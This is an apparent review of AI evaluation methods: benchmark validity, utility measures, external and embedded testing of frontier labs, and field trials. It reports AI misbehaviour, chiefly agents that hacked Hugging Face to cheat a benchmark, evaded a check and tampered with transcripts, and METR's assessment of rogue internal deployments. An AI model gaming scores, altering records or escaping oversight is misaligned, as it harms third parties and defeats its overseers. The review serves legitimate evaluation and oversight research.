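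The agency might define **spread** as the number of other people who hear the claim from a user within a week. Spread is the hardest to measure because a lab's usage logs end with the conversation, people share much of what they hear in person or in private messages, and the same claim may already be circulating for other reasons. Volunteers' diaries and a search of public posts would together give a rough estimate at best.

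The levels matter because a model can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose model A gives false replies 3% of the time, and 20% of readers believe them because they are fluent, while model B gives false replies 6% of the time, but only 5% of readers believe them. Per million replies, A misleads 6,000 people and B misleads 3,000, yet a benchmark of factual accuracy would rank A higher.

### Checking what the number means

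Nobody has a list of correct answers for an abstract concept, so Wallach and colleagues recommend collecting several kinds of evidence that a measure is valid. They describe seven checks, which the health agency could apply to its 3% figure.

| Check | What the agency would ask |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the definition look reasonable to, say, a nurse? |
| Content validity | Does it cover the important parts of the concept, and do the instructions to raters match it? |
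| Convergent validity | Do the results agree with those of an established method, such as professional fact-checking? |
| Discriminant validity | Do they differ from measures of something else, such as a negative tone about vaccines? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do they confirm what is already known, for example that models make more errors about recent events? |
| Predictive validity | Do they predict something outside the test, such as complaints from users? |
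| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on the results? |

A nurse might object that the definition misses true but misleading statements, which is a fault in the definition. If the raters had flagged myths that a reply was correcting, the fault would be in the instrument. If the agency keeps these two faults separate, it knows what to fix, and patients or doctors can argue about the definition without reading any code. The last check is for side effects of measuring. If the lab trained its model to avoid everything raters flagged, the model might stop discussing vaccine myths at all, and worried parents would have to ask somewhere else.

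Desai and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the framework, have tried two of these checks on a large scale. They labeled each benchmark with what its makers said it measured, such as "reasoning" or "bias", and compared how the benchmarks ranked the 53 models. If two benchmarks both measure bias, a model that ranks high on one should usually rank high on the other. After dropping eight benchmarks for technical reasons, they found that correlations between benchmarks for the same safety concept (bias, refusing harmful requests or detecting unsafe content) were often close to zero or negative. They also found that reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with each other, so the two labels may not describe different things.

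Their most useful result concerns BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (error range 0.07 to 0.23). Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result for new commercial models, so a lab could appear to have reduced bias when it had mainly improved reasoning.

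Benchmarks that used a language model to grade the answers also resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same concept did. Agreement between two automated tests of vaccine misinformation should therefore not reassure the health agency, because it may come from tendencies the graders share.

This does not prove that safety benchmarks are badly made. Desai and colleagues note that safety may consist of several things that need not be correlated. Their analysis also does not remove the effect of general ability, which may raise a model's score on almost everything. Some benchmarks passed easily. For example, OR-Bench, which measures whether models refuse harmless requests, matched its own label far better than any label for capability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies a latent factor model, a statistical method for finding an underlying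 ability shared by several tests, to the same two checks.

### Utility and the next Turing tests

These checks help researchers measure a chosen concept well, but they do not help researchers choose the concept, as Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge. Two publications from 2026 propose measuring what happens to the people who use AI.

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, collected 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which systems did well on standard measures but disappointed in use. They find three recurring faults. First, developers treat something easy to count as the goal. For example, AI coding tools passed functional tests, but nearly 40% of their solutions in one study had security weaknesses. Second, evaluators mistake performance with AI for lasting skill, as when students finish more exercises with a chatbot but learn no more. Third,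 averages hide the people for whom a system fails.

Their remedy is to measure utility, which they define as the change in a person's ability to reach a goal because of using the AI:

utility = capability after using the AI − capability before using it

Capability here is a list of indicators, such as speed, safety and retention, for a particular person, goal and setting at a particular time. The results depend heavily on the choice of starting point. Suppose a student scores 50 on a test alone and 80 with a chatbot, and three months later scores 45 alone. The chatbot added 30 points as immediate help, but as teaching it appears to have lowered the student's unaided score by 5 points.

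Even that figure may understate the loss, because students normally improve over three months. If similar classmates without the chatbot had gone from 50 to 60, the loss would be 15 points. Before-and-after measurements therefore show the effect of AI only when there is a comparison group. Mondal and Bhardwaj's full procedure includes such a group. An evaluator would list the people affected and their goals, choose valid indicators for each goal, predict how AI might change people's abilities, and then compare people alone, AI alone and the two together over time.

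They illustrate this with invented figures for a hypothetical company that is deciding whether to give a coding assistant to 5,000 engineers. The vendor reports that the tool passes 89% of coding tests and that tasks close 32% faster. The full procedure gives a utility of +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors and −0.5 for security review. The example shows clearly how an average can hide negative results.

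The 28 cases are weaker evidence than Mondal and Bhardwaj suggest. Mondal and Bhardwaj call the gap between benchmarks and usefulness systematic, but a set of cases made up of disappointing systems cannot show how common such systems are. Some of the systems were also not generative AI, including a hospital alarm that missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. The cases do show that the three faults occur in very different fields, which is enough to justify checking for them.

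"The next Turing tests", an article in *Science* by seven researchers including Weidinger, has a similar aim. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in written conversation. According to King's E-Lab's *Imitation and Intelligence*, James Manyika of Google said at a Cambridge conference for the test's 75th anniversary that AI had passed it, and asked what should come next. According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary by the Cambridge University research centre CHIA, the *Science* article proposes judging AI from three standpoints instead of comparing it with humans. Diversity concerns whether a system has the right strengths and weaknesses for a particular role. Partnership concerns whether working with AI makes people more capable or leaves them dependent and less skilled. Systemicity concerns whether a use of AI is good for society as a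 whole, including people who never chose to use it.

Partnership is close to what Mondal and Bhardwaj call utility, and systemicity covers the feedback effects that speakers in Santa Fe wanted to measure. "Tests" is a loose term for these standpoints, though. As CHIA summarises them, they give researchers areas to examine but no task, score or threshold that a system could pass or fail.

### Objections and replies

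Many people doubt that the central concepts in AI measurement can be defined. At a Stanford workshop, the organisers asked participants how far they agreed with a series of provocative statements. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) reports almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means in AI, or on whether AI has such a property. Disputed definitions are also common in benchmark articles. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of these articles defined what they measured, but that nearly half of those definitions were contested.

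Wallach and colleagues ask researchers to state which meaning they chose, so that others can dispute it, rather than requiring everyone to agree. If one team counts only false statements about vaccines as misinformation and another includes misleading omissions, both can publish, and readers will know why the figures differ. This is a good answer to disagreement about misinformation, but a less convincing one for reasoning, where the dispute is partly about whether there is anything to measure. It also leaves a good deal of power with whoever writes the definition. A lab could define misinformation so narrowly that its model hardly ever produced any, and outsiders could object only if the lab published the definition.

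Another worry is that social scientists are poor teachers of measurement because their own measurements often fail. Chouldechova and colleagues partly confirm this, noting that Adcock and Collier wrote their framework because they thought political scientists were neglecting validity. Validity checks can also mislead. The Apgar score, which doctors use to rate the health of newborns, adds up five signs that need not correlate. Desai and colleagues point out that a researcher who expected them to correlate would wrongly reject the score.

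The reply is that the framework helps researchers find faults in measures but does not guarantee good ones. Wallach and colleagues say it is "not a panacea" and that better measurement does not automatically lead to better policy. They also warn against simply giving AI systems tests that psychologists designed for people. The objection is therefore a reason to use the framework's checks with judgement. It would justify abandoning them only if AI researchers had something better, and the results for BBQ suggest they do not.

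Cost is the most serious practical objection. A study of one chatbot in one clinic takes months, and its result may not apply to another clinic, while a benchmark ranks fifty models in a few days. Weidinger and colleagues would start with the highest-risk uses, such as medicine and law. Mondal and Bhardwaj reply that the cost of an evaluation should be compared with the cost of the harm it prevents. That is fair in principle, but it assumes the evaluation would have caught the problem and somebody would have acted on it.

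Mondal and Bhardwaj also suggest simulating users with language models to save time. They recognise that a simulated user may share the blind spots of the system under test, so they would use simulations only after checking them against data from real use. That restriction is sensible, but it means someone still has to pay for the slow studies first.

Schwartz and Waters propose sharing the expense. Their Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation, based at Virginia State University, plans to have large panels of people carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and describe how they used, adapted or gave up on them. It would turn the results into indicators that different organisations can compare. Chouldechova and colleagues' four-part sentence also helps with comparison. If one study measures misinformation in typical use and another measures it under deliberate attack,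 the sentence shows that the populations differ, which can stop people from treating the results as comparable.

### Proposals in practice

Researchers have put the checks for validity into practice the most. Desai and colleagues applied them to real benchmarks and released their data, so the maker of a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and see which existing benchmarks it resembles. Wallach and colleagues draw on their experience of evaluating AI systems in industry, so Microsoft probably uses parts of their framework, although they do not report results from it.

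Weidinger and colleagues propose learning from real use, and some of this work had begun before they published. They cite Clio (now Anthropic Insights) and WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests. For institutions, they cite early government efforts such as ARIA, a pilot by the US standards agency NIST. Schwartz and Waters were still developing their shared facilities when they described them in 2026. Some organisers of the Stanford workshop have begun a common dictionary of AI traits, modelled on one in cognitive science.

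Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* gives the programme of a first workshop for researchers in the field, in San Francisco on 9 October 2026. The panel includes Raji, Wallach and Angelina Wang, who worked on several of these papers. The topics include how to measure systems whose developers train them to do well on the measure, a problem the frameworks of 2024 and 2025 hardly address.

Mondal and Bhardwaj's procedure and the public database of deployment results they want to go with it are still proposals. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that an international network of such government institutes agreed at a meeting in San Diego on the general principle that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them. The members had not settled on a method.

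## Model tests by governments and non-profit evaluators

Outside teams have tested OpenAI's models before release since GPT-4 (2023). Some work for governments and others for non-profits such as METR, an American organisation that studies what AI systems can do on their own and how dangerous that could become. They mostly test for abilities that worry security officials, such as hacking computers, helping with biological weapons or deceiving the people in charge of the model. This is a much narrower subject than AI in use, but it is probably where outsiders have come closest to seeing what a lab's own staff see.

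### From contract to publication

Testers sign a contract before a test begins. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with testers. The testers promise confidentiality, and OpenAI offers all of them money or free use of its models regardless of the results, though some decline the money.

By default, OpenAI gives testers a model that is public or ready for release, but it gives deeper access when a test requires it. A model with safeguards may refuse questions about viruses, which prevents testers from measuring what it can do. For GPT-5, teams working on biology and cybersecurity therefore tested versions with and without safeguards. Several other teams could read the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working out an answer, which may reveal that it is deliberately doing badly on a test. Testers of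 o3 also received early checkpoints, which are versions saved during training, as well as release candidates, according to OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).

Outside teams then choose or write their own tasks. METR, for example, uses tasks to calculate a model's time horizon, its best-known measure. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, has the model attempt each one several times, and fits a curve that relates the model's success to the time people needed. If a model succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a person one hour, 50% of those that take four hours and 20% of those that take sixteen, its time horizon is four hours, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The result also depends on the testers' effort, because a model may do better on the same tasks if they give it better tools or a larger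 budget.

Outside evaluators sometimes review a lab's tests instead of running their own. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see how far a malicious user could get. Few outsiders have the computing power to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods over several weeks, then published which recommendations it accepted and why it rejected the rest. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it asked specialists to try biological scenarios of their own and judge how much the model would help a novice. Their judgments are guesses, and a trial with real novices could easily give a different answer.

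The lab has the most power at the end, when testers want to publish. In the contract excerpts, testers keep the right to use their work for research but must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular that were published after such a check. These reports prove that outsiders can publish, but they can't show how often OpenAI refused approval or how often testers softened a sentence in advance.

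In September 2026 OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include time for the company to fix findings before publication. This is sensible when a finding would help an attacker, but less so when it is only embarrassing.

### The British and American institutes

The American counterpart to UK AISI, the British government's institute, is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In August 2024 NIST announced agreements that gave the American institute access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The two institutes published joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. Both tests covered biology, hacking and software development. The Claude test also covered safeguards, which the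 American team could usually get round with public techniques.

OpenAI later named both institutes among the testers of o3, and it still listed its work with them in November 2025. Google DeepMind and UK AISI signed a memorandum on joint safety and security research in December 2025. These arrangements are voluntary, so a lab that dislikes the results can stop cooperating.

CAISI doesn't need an agreement with the developer to test a model that anyone can download. In September 2025 it published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. The comparison included tests of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a web browser. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were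 given. The US commerce secretary, whose department includes NIST, presented the results as evidence that American AI dominates. The measurement may be sound despite the government's interest in the result, but outsiders would need CAISI's methods and data to check it.

### What the international network agreed

Checking is easier if institutes test in similar ways. Ten members founded an international network in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. UK AISI coordinates the network in 2026. Its *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports what members agreed around their 2025 meeting in San Diego.

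They agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before designing it, and then choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in expected use. Reports should describe each evaluation separately and in enough detail for others to repeat it, state how uncertain the results are, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. Evaluators should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts of what the model did. They should also consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards that work in one language or culture may fail in another.

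Few would object to these points, but the members left the more difficult choices open. They had not settled how to test whole AI systems, which measures to prioritize when money and staff are short, or how flexible a standard report should be. They were also undecided on whether every evaluation needs a risk model, which explains how the thing measured could lead to real harm. Many public benchmarks have no such model, though a test of hacking skill has an obvious one.

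The last open question was how much to publish. A full description of a biology test would let other scientists repeat it, but might also help someone develop the dangerous ability being tested. The network gives no rule for resolving this conflict. It also does not address labs' commercial secrets, which have so far been a more common reason for redactions in non-profits' work.

### METR's assessment of four labs

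Most tests concern a single model that is about to be released. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is broader and assesses companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. They also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was improving. METR intends to repeat the assessment periodically, whether or not a company is about to release anything, because a model can do damage inside a lab long before the public sees it.

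METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public evidence could appear in the public report. METR said the companies had no editorial control. This is better than letting them approve the whole text, because they could withhold evidence but not change METR's conclusions. METR also surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about how they used AI at work. During the same period, a METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring.

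METR mainly examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run inside the company without permission and pursue their own goals. It divided this question into means, motive and opportunity. According to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), 80,000 Hours' notes to an interview programme, agents had all three at each of the four companies, at least for a minimal rogue deployment. They were still very bad at important parts of the process, so they could not yet cause meaningful damage.

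METR concluded that models were able enough, and defences weak enough, for such a deployment to begin. It did not report finding one that had succeeded in doing serious harm. The reassuring half of the finding depended on the models of early 2026 being clumsy, and it may no longer hold because labs have since released much stronger ones. The companies supplied much of the evidence themselves, and the public cannot check whether they left anything out. Still, as far as the public record shows, no outsider had published a comparison of this type before, and the four companies were very unlikely to have shared their files with one another because they are competitors.

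METR also reviews the risk reports that labs write about themselves. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) deals with Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. Models had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's own tests of autonomy, so the tests could no longer distinguish a safe level of ability from a dangerous one. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees, who judged that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher there. That is a very small sample, and the employees have an interest in the answer, but given the limits of the tests, they may have been the best source available.

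### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must attack a piece of software through a particular known weakness. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but many found a way to communicate, and hundreds of them hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR to look into the agents' behaviour.

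METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. They were apparently trying to learn how the benchmark, ExploitGym, scored them so that they could cheat. According to ExploitGym's developers, roughly 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be attacked in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks had a strong reason to look for another route. The agents also tried hard to defeat a check on how they did the tasks, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on.

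The broken tasks matter as much to test designers as the attack does. A benchmark with impossible questions measures hacking skill poorly, because only an agent that cheats successfully can pass them. In this case, the impossible questions also seem to have prompted the misconduct. Agents in ordinary use get impossible requests too, but METR could not say how often they respond this way, and one very large experiment is not enough to infer a rate.

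#### How the investigators worked

Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data, and the number of transcripts rose from about 285 to about 1,300. They also received the messages and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

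The extra visits improved the final data, which the investigators checked by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that the data covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages, and a bit over 90% of those agents' activity on the message board. Some records were unreliable because agents had tampered with small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts. METR saw no sign of tampering extensive enough to change its findings, but could not rule it out.

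The three investigators could not read so much text themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the incident were instances of the same model. The investigators caught GPT-5.6 Sol making errors and accepting the agents' own view of what they had done, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They say a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes. Their counts are therefore more trustworthy than their account of what the agents were thinking.

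OpenAI's limits on the investigation were at least as important. OpenAI set the dates and agreed with METR on seven questions. These did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether safeguards had worked or how well OpenAI had responded. The investigators could not run the main model, an unreleased research system, because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it. OpenAI could redact any non-public information and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

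METR was unusually frank about needing good relations with the labs and not wanting to discourage them from inviting investigators. It says these concerns affected its decisions about wording and redaction, but not its substantive conclusions. Even if that is true, an investigator with legal powers might have written a harsher document.

OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day in August. METR had not seen it in advance and did not verify it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not known its agents were hacking Hugging Face while it was happening. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation requires running all the models involved, having complete records, interviewing staff, and searching the training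 data for similar behaviour. By that standard, the investigation in July and August had good records and interviews but lacked access to the model and the training data, so it could establish what happened much better than why it happened.

### Embedded assessors

The incident strengthened an argument that evaluators were already making. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the London-based evaluator Apollo Research, points out that a test of the finished model could not have caught behaviour that arose much earlier. Some risks also depend as much on a company's monitoring and habits as on the model, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo proposes embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's. Apollo sells its expertise in this area, so it is not neutral, but its argument about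 timing is hard to fault.

Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit independent evaluators. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic also works with the non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

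Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The table compares the terms.

| Arrangement | Access | Scope | Who may redact | Who may delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
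| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six staff | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models and safety practices | Anthropic, within narrow limits | Anthropic has no veto over publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved employees | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI, for confidential information but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request a delay |
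| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitoring is to follow | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI may request a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site; a handful of models, with chains of thought; selected internal tests and transcripts | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | OpenAI, for non-public information; no results on internal-only models | OpenAI sees the report first and may request a delay |
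| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, studied with Goodfire's own software | Monitoring and debugging of training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI may request a delay |

(Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and a scoring system rewards the attempts that succeed.)

OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says that its access as an assessor is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards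 exist yet for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also says that nobody had set standards for access or reporting. The lack of standards explains some differences between the two companies, but it did not stop Anthropic from giving METR more access.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but criticises the terms. He suggests Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire's work may well make models safer, but readers should not count it as independent scrutiny the way they might count Apollo's reports.

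Two of the restrictions could keep important results from the public. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal. If Transluce found something similar in such a model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public. On this point, Transluce's terms are stricter than METR's were in August.

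The assessors negotiated some protection. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its working conditions in public as essential to the deal. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions, so readers will know roughly where the gaps are.

Whether an assessor most needs more access depends on what it is testing. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) studied how far access, data and computing power can replace one another. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what each one received. More queries and computing power helped more than access to a model's internals when the auditors estimated whether the model treated two groups differently. Internal access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped a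 model's real answer for a false one. For catching lies by language models, most of the benefit came from the first level of internal access, and deeper access did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie.

These auditors were programs working on simplified tasks, and 3,150 of the models they examined were small classifiers, so the results are not a sound basis for deciding how many documents Apollo should see. They do suggest that a lab that refuses one kind of access could offer another instead for some questions, but not all. For example, more computing power would not have let METR interview an employee whom OpenAI had put off limits.

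### The dismissals at OpenAI

The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers also makes it uncertain whether employees feel free to talk. OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

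The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. OpenAI may sincerely believe that the way somebody spoke to METR breached its information policy, and Korbak may just as sincerely see the conversation as ordinary work. Without the messages and the policy, outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissal was fair. Whoever was right, an OpenAI employee who has followed the dispute has a reason to say less to an assessor, even an approved one, and the assessor cannot easily tell an employee with nothing to report from one who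 is being careful. Publishing clear rules on what staff may tell assessors would help, and would also protect OpenAI from the suspicion that it makes up the rules afterwards.

### Ordinary use and the ARIA pilot

Even with good access, these evaluators mostly learn what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to do something. If a model without safeguards gives experts detailed help with a dangerous procedure, the lab learns that a great deal depends on the safeguards, but not how many users ask for such help, how often the public version gives it or what happens next. Similarly, a long time horizon doesn't show that an office gets more done, because METR chooses the tasks and checks the answers, which office workers have to do themselves. METR has come closer to measuring real use by studying logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

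Embedded assessors will not fill this gap soon. OpenAI's first assessments cover training and use inside the company, so outsiders will learn more about how models are developed but not about how the public uses them.

NIST launched ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) in 2024 to bring testing closer to how people actually use AI. The programme puts the same application through three kinds of test. In model testing, evaluators check whether the application does what its developer claims. In red-teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it much as they would in daily life.

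The pilot used harmless scenarios in place of dangerous ones. In one, an application had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, to represent any system that must withhold some information. In the others, applications planned meals for people with different dietary needs and gave travel advice. NIST had annotators label the conversations and asked the testers for their views on them, so it could compare an application's failures with what people noticed.

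ARIA is useful because it compares results from the three kinds of test. An application might reveal spoilers to almost every determined attacker but hardly ever to an ordinary viewer, or it might resist attacks but reveal the ending when someone asks whether a series is worth finishing. A red-team report alone would be misleading in both cases. However, NIST's field testers followed an assigned scenario, knew they were in a test and had little to lose from a spoiled plot. People who ask a chatbot about a lump or a debt may read its answer very differently.

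## Randomised trials in schools, clinics and daily use

Researchers who run a randomised trial can attribute later differences between the groups to the AI tool with some confidence, but they still have to choose what to measure. The Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank, and its partners sort the options into four levels: whether the system works as intended, whether people keep using it, whether it changes what they think or do, and whether it improves their lives, for example through better literacy, crop yields or income.

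CGD's *The London Convening* traces the levels to non-profits building AI products in an accelerator run by the Agency Fund, which supports development projects. In December 2025, 30 experts met in London to debate the levels. CGD wanted a shared vocabulary because technologists tend to use "evaluation" for the first level and economists tend to use it for the last. The experts also wanted evaluators to check subgroups at every level, because a product can help the average user but harm others.

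The table shows what researchers measured in three trials of lab models.

| Trial | Works as intended? | Do people use it? | Changes what they think or do? | Improves their lives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Sierra Leone | How often Gemini asked guiding questions or gave answers | Hours of use | What pupils tried to get from the conversations | Mathematics test |
| AI Consult in Kenya | Experts' ratings of its most serious alerts | Automatic, so clinicians did not have to open it | Whether clinicians followed advice; quality of diagnoses and treatment plans | Treatment failure within 14 days |
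| ChatGPT and loneliness | Emotional cues in ChatGPT's replies | Minutes per day | Emotional dependence and compulsive use | Loneliness and contact with other people |

### Gemini lessons in Sierra Leone

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone, with 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older. Google DeepMind led the research overall, and Fab AI, which works on technology for the children who learn least, led the evaluation of Gemini's effect. EducAid, a charity that runs free schools in the country, organised the work in schools. The consultancy Laterite collected the data, and another consultancy, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and scored the tests. The Gates Foundation and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, supported the project. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with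 AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, also credits the education ministry with support.

The researchers randomly chose which classes within each school and grade would use Gemini. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register run by American economists, lists 24 classrooms in each group. Teachers in the Gemini group used it in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks, or 12 hours in all. The teacher introduced a topic, pupils worked with Gemini in pairs on a shared tablet or computer, and the class then discussed what it had learned. Pupils used Gemini's Guided Learning mode, which mostly asks questions that lead towards an answer. Every teacher attended the same day of training before learning which classes would use Gemini, so the training alone cannot explain the result.

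Pupils in the Gemini classrooms gained 0.258 standard deviations (SD) more than the others. The SD measures how widely scores are spread. On a test with an average of 50 marks and an SD of 20, the difference would be about five marks, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The margin of error is wide, from 0.027 to 0.488 SD, or from half a mark to almost ten.

Google and Fab AI also express the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. This is the same result as the five marks, though it sounds much larger. It implies that pupils in those countries usually gain about 0.15 to 0.22 SD in a year, so the figure depends as much on their slow normal progress as on Gemini's effect. Other trials provide a better comparison. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) cites a median effect of 0.10 SD from 747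 education trials with standardised tests, and 0.29 SD for structured tutoring by people. Its own average across 14 experiments on AI and learning is 0.19 SD. The Sierra Leone result is large compared with these effects, but not extraordinary.

Stronger pupils gained much more. The effect grew by 0.195 SD for every SD a pupil started above the average. On that pattern, a pupil who started one SD above average gained about 0.45 SD, while one who started one SD below gained about 0.06 SD, barely enough to move up one place among 100 pupils. The researchers suspect that low motivation, poor reading and unfamiliarity with computers held weaker pupils back. For a ministry that wants to help children who have fallen behind, the 0.06 SD gain is more relevant than the average effect.

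In the Gemini classrooms, 69% of pupils reached the requested 12 hours of use, whereas take-up of voluntary educational technology is often around 5%. Google and Fab AI estimate that 12 hours of use raises scores by 0.38 SD. This is essentially the main result of 0.258 SD adjusted for pupils who used Gemini less (0.258 divided by 69% is about 0.37), so it is not separate evidence that longer use works better.

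The trial compared ordinary lessons with a package of devices, pair work, lesson plans and Gemini, so it cannot isolate Gemini's effect. Google and Fab AI acknowledge this and describe the teachers' role as essential. Many teachers taught classes in both groups. The researchers point out that if ideas from the Gemini lessons had spread to ordinary ones, the trial would have underestimated the package's effect. It could also have overestimated the effect, because teachers who spent time preparing Gemini lessons may have had less time for their other classes.

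The evidence at the first level comes from 113,344 messages. About 76% of Gemini's messages asked guiding questions and 2% gave direct solutions. Another Gemini model classified the messages, which is a reason to treat these figures more cautiously than the test scores.

The researchers took good precautions against bias in the scores. They registered an analysis plan that readers can check, and Oxford MeasurEd scored the tests without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. However, a Google employee led the preparation of the report, and readers cannot rerun the analysis because the registry entry lists no data available to outsiders, even on request.

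### AI Consult and the patients who didn't get better

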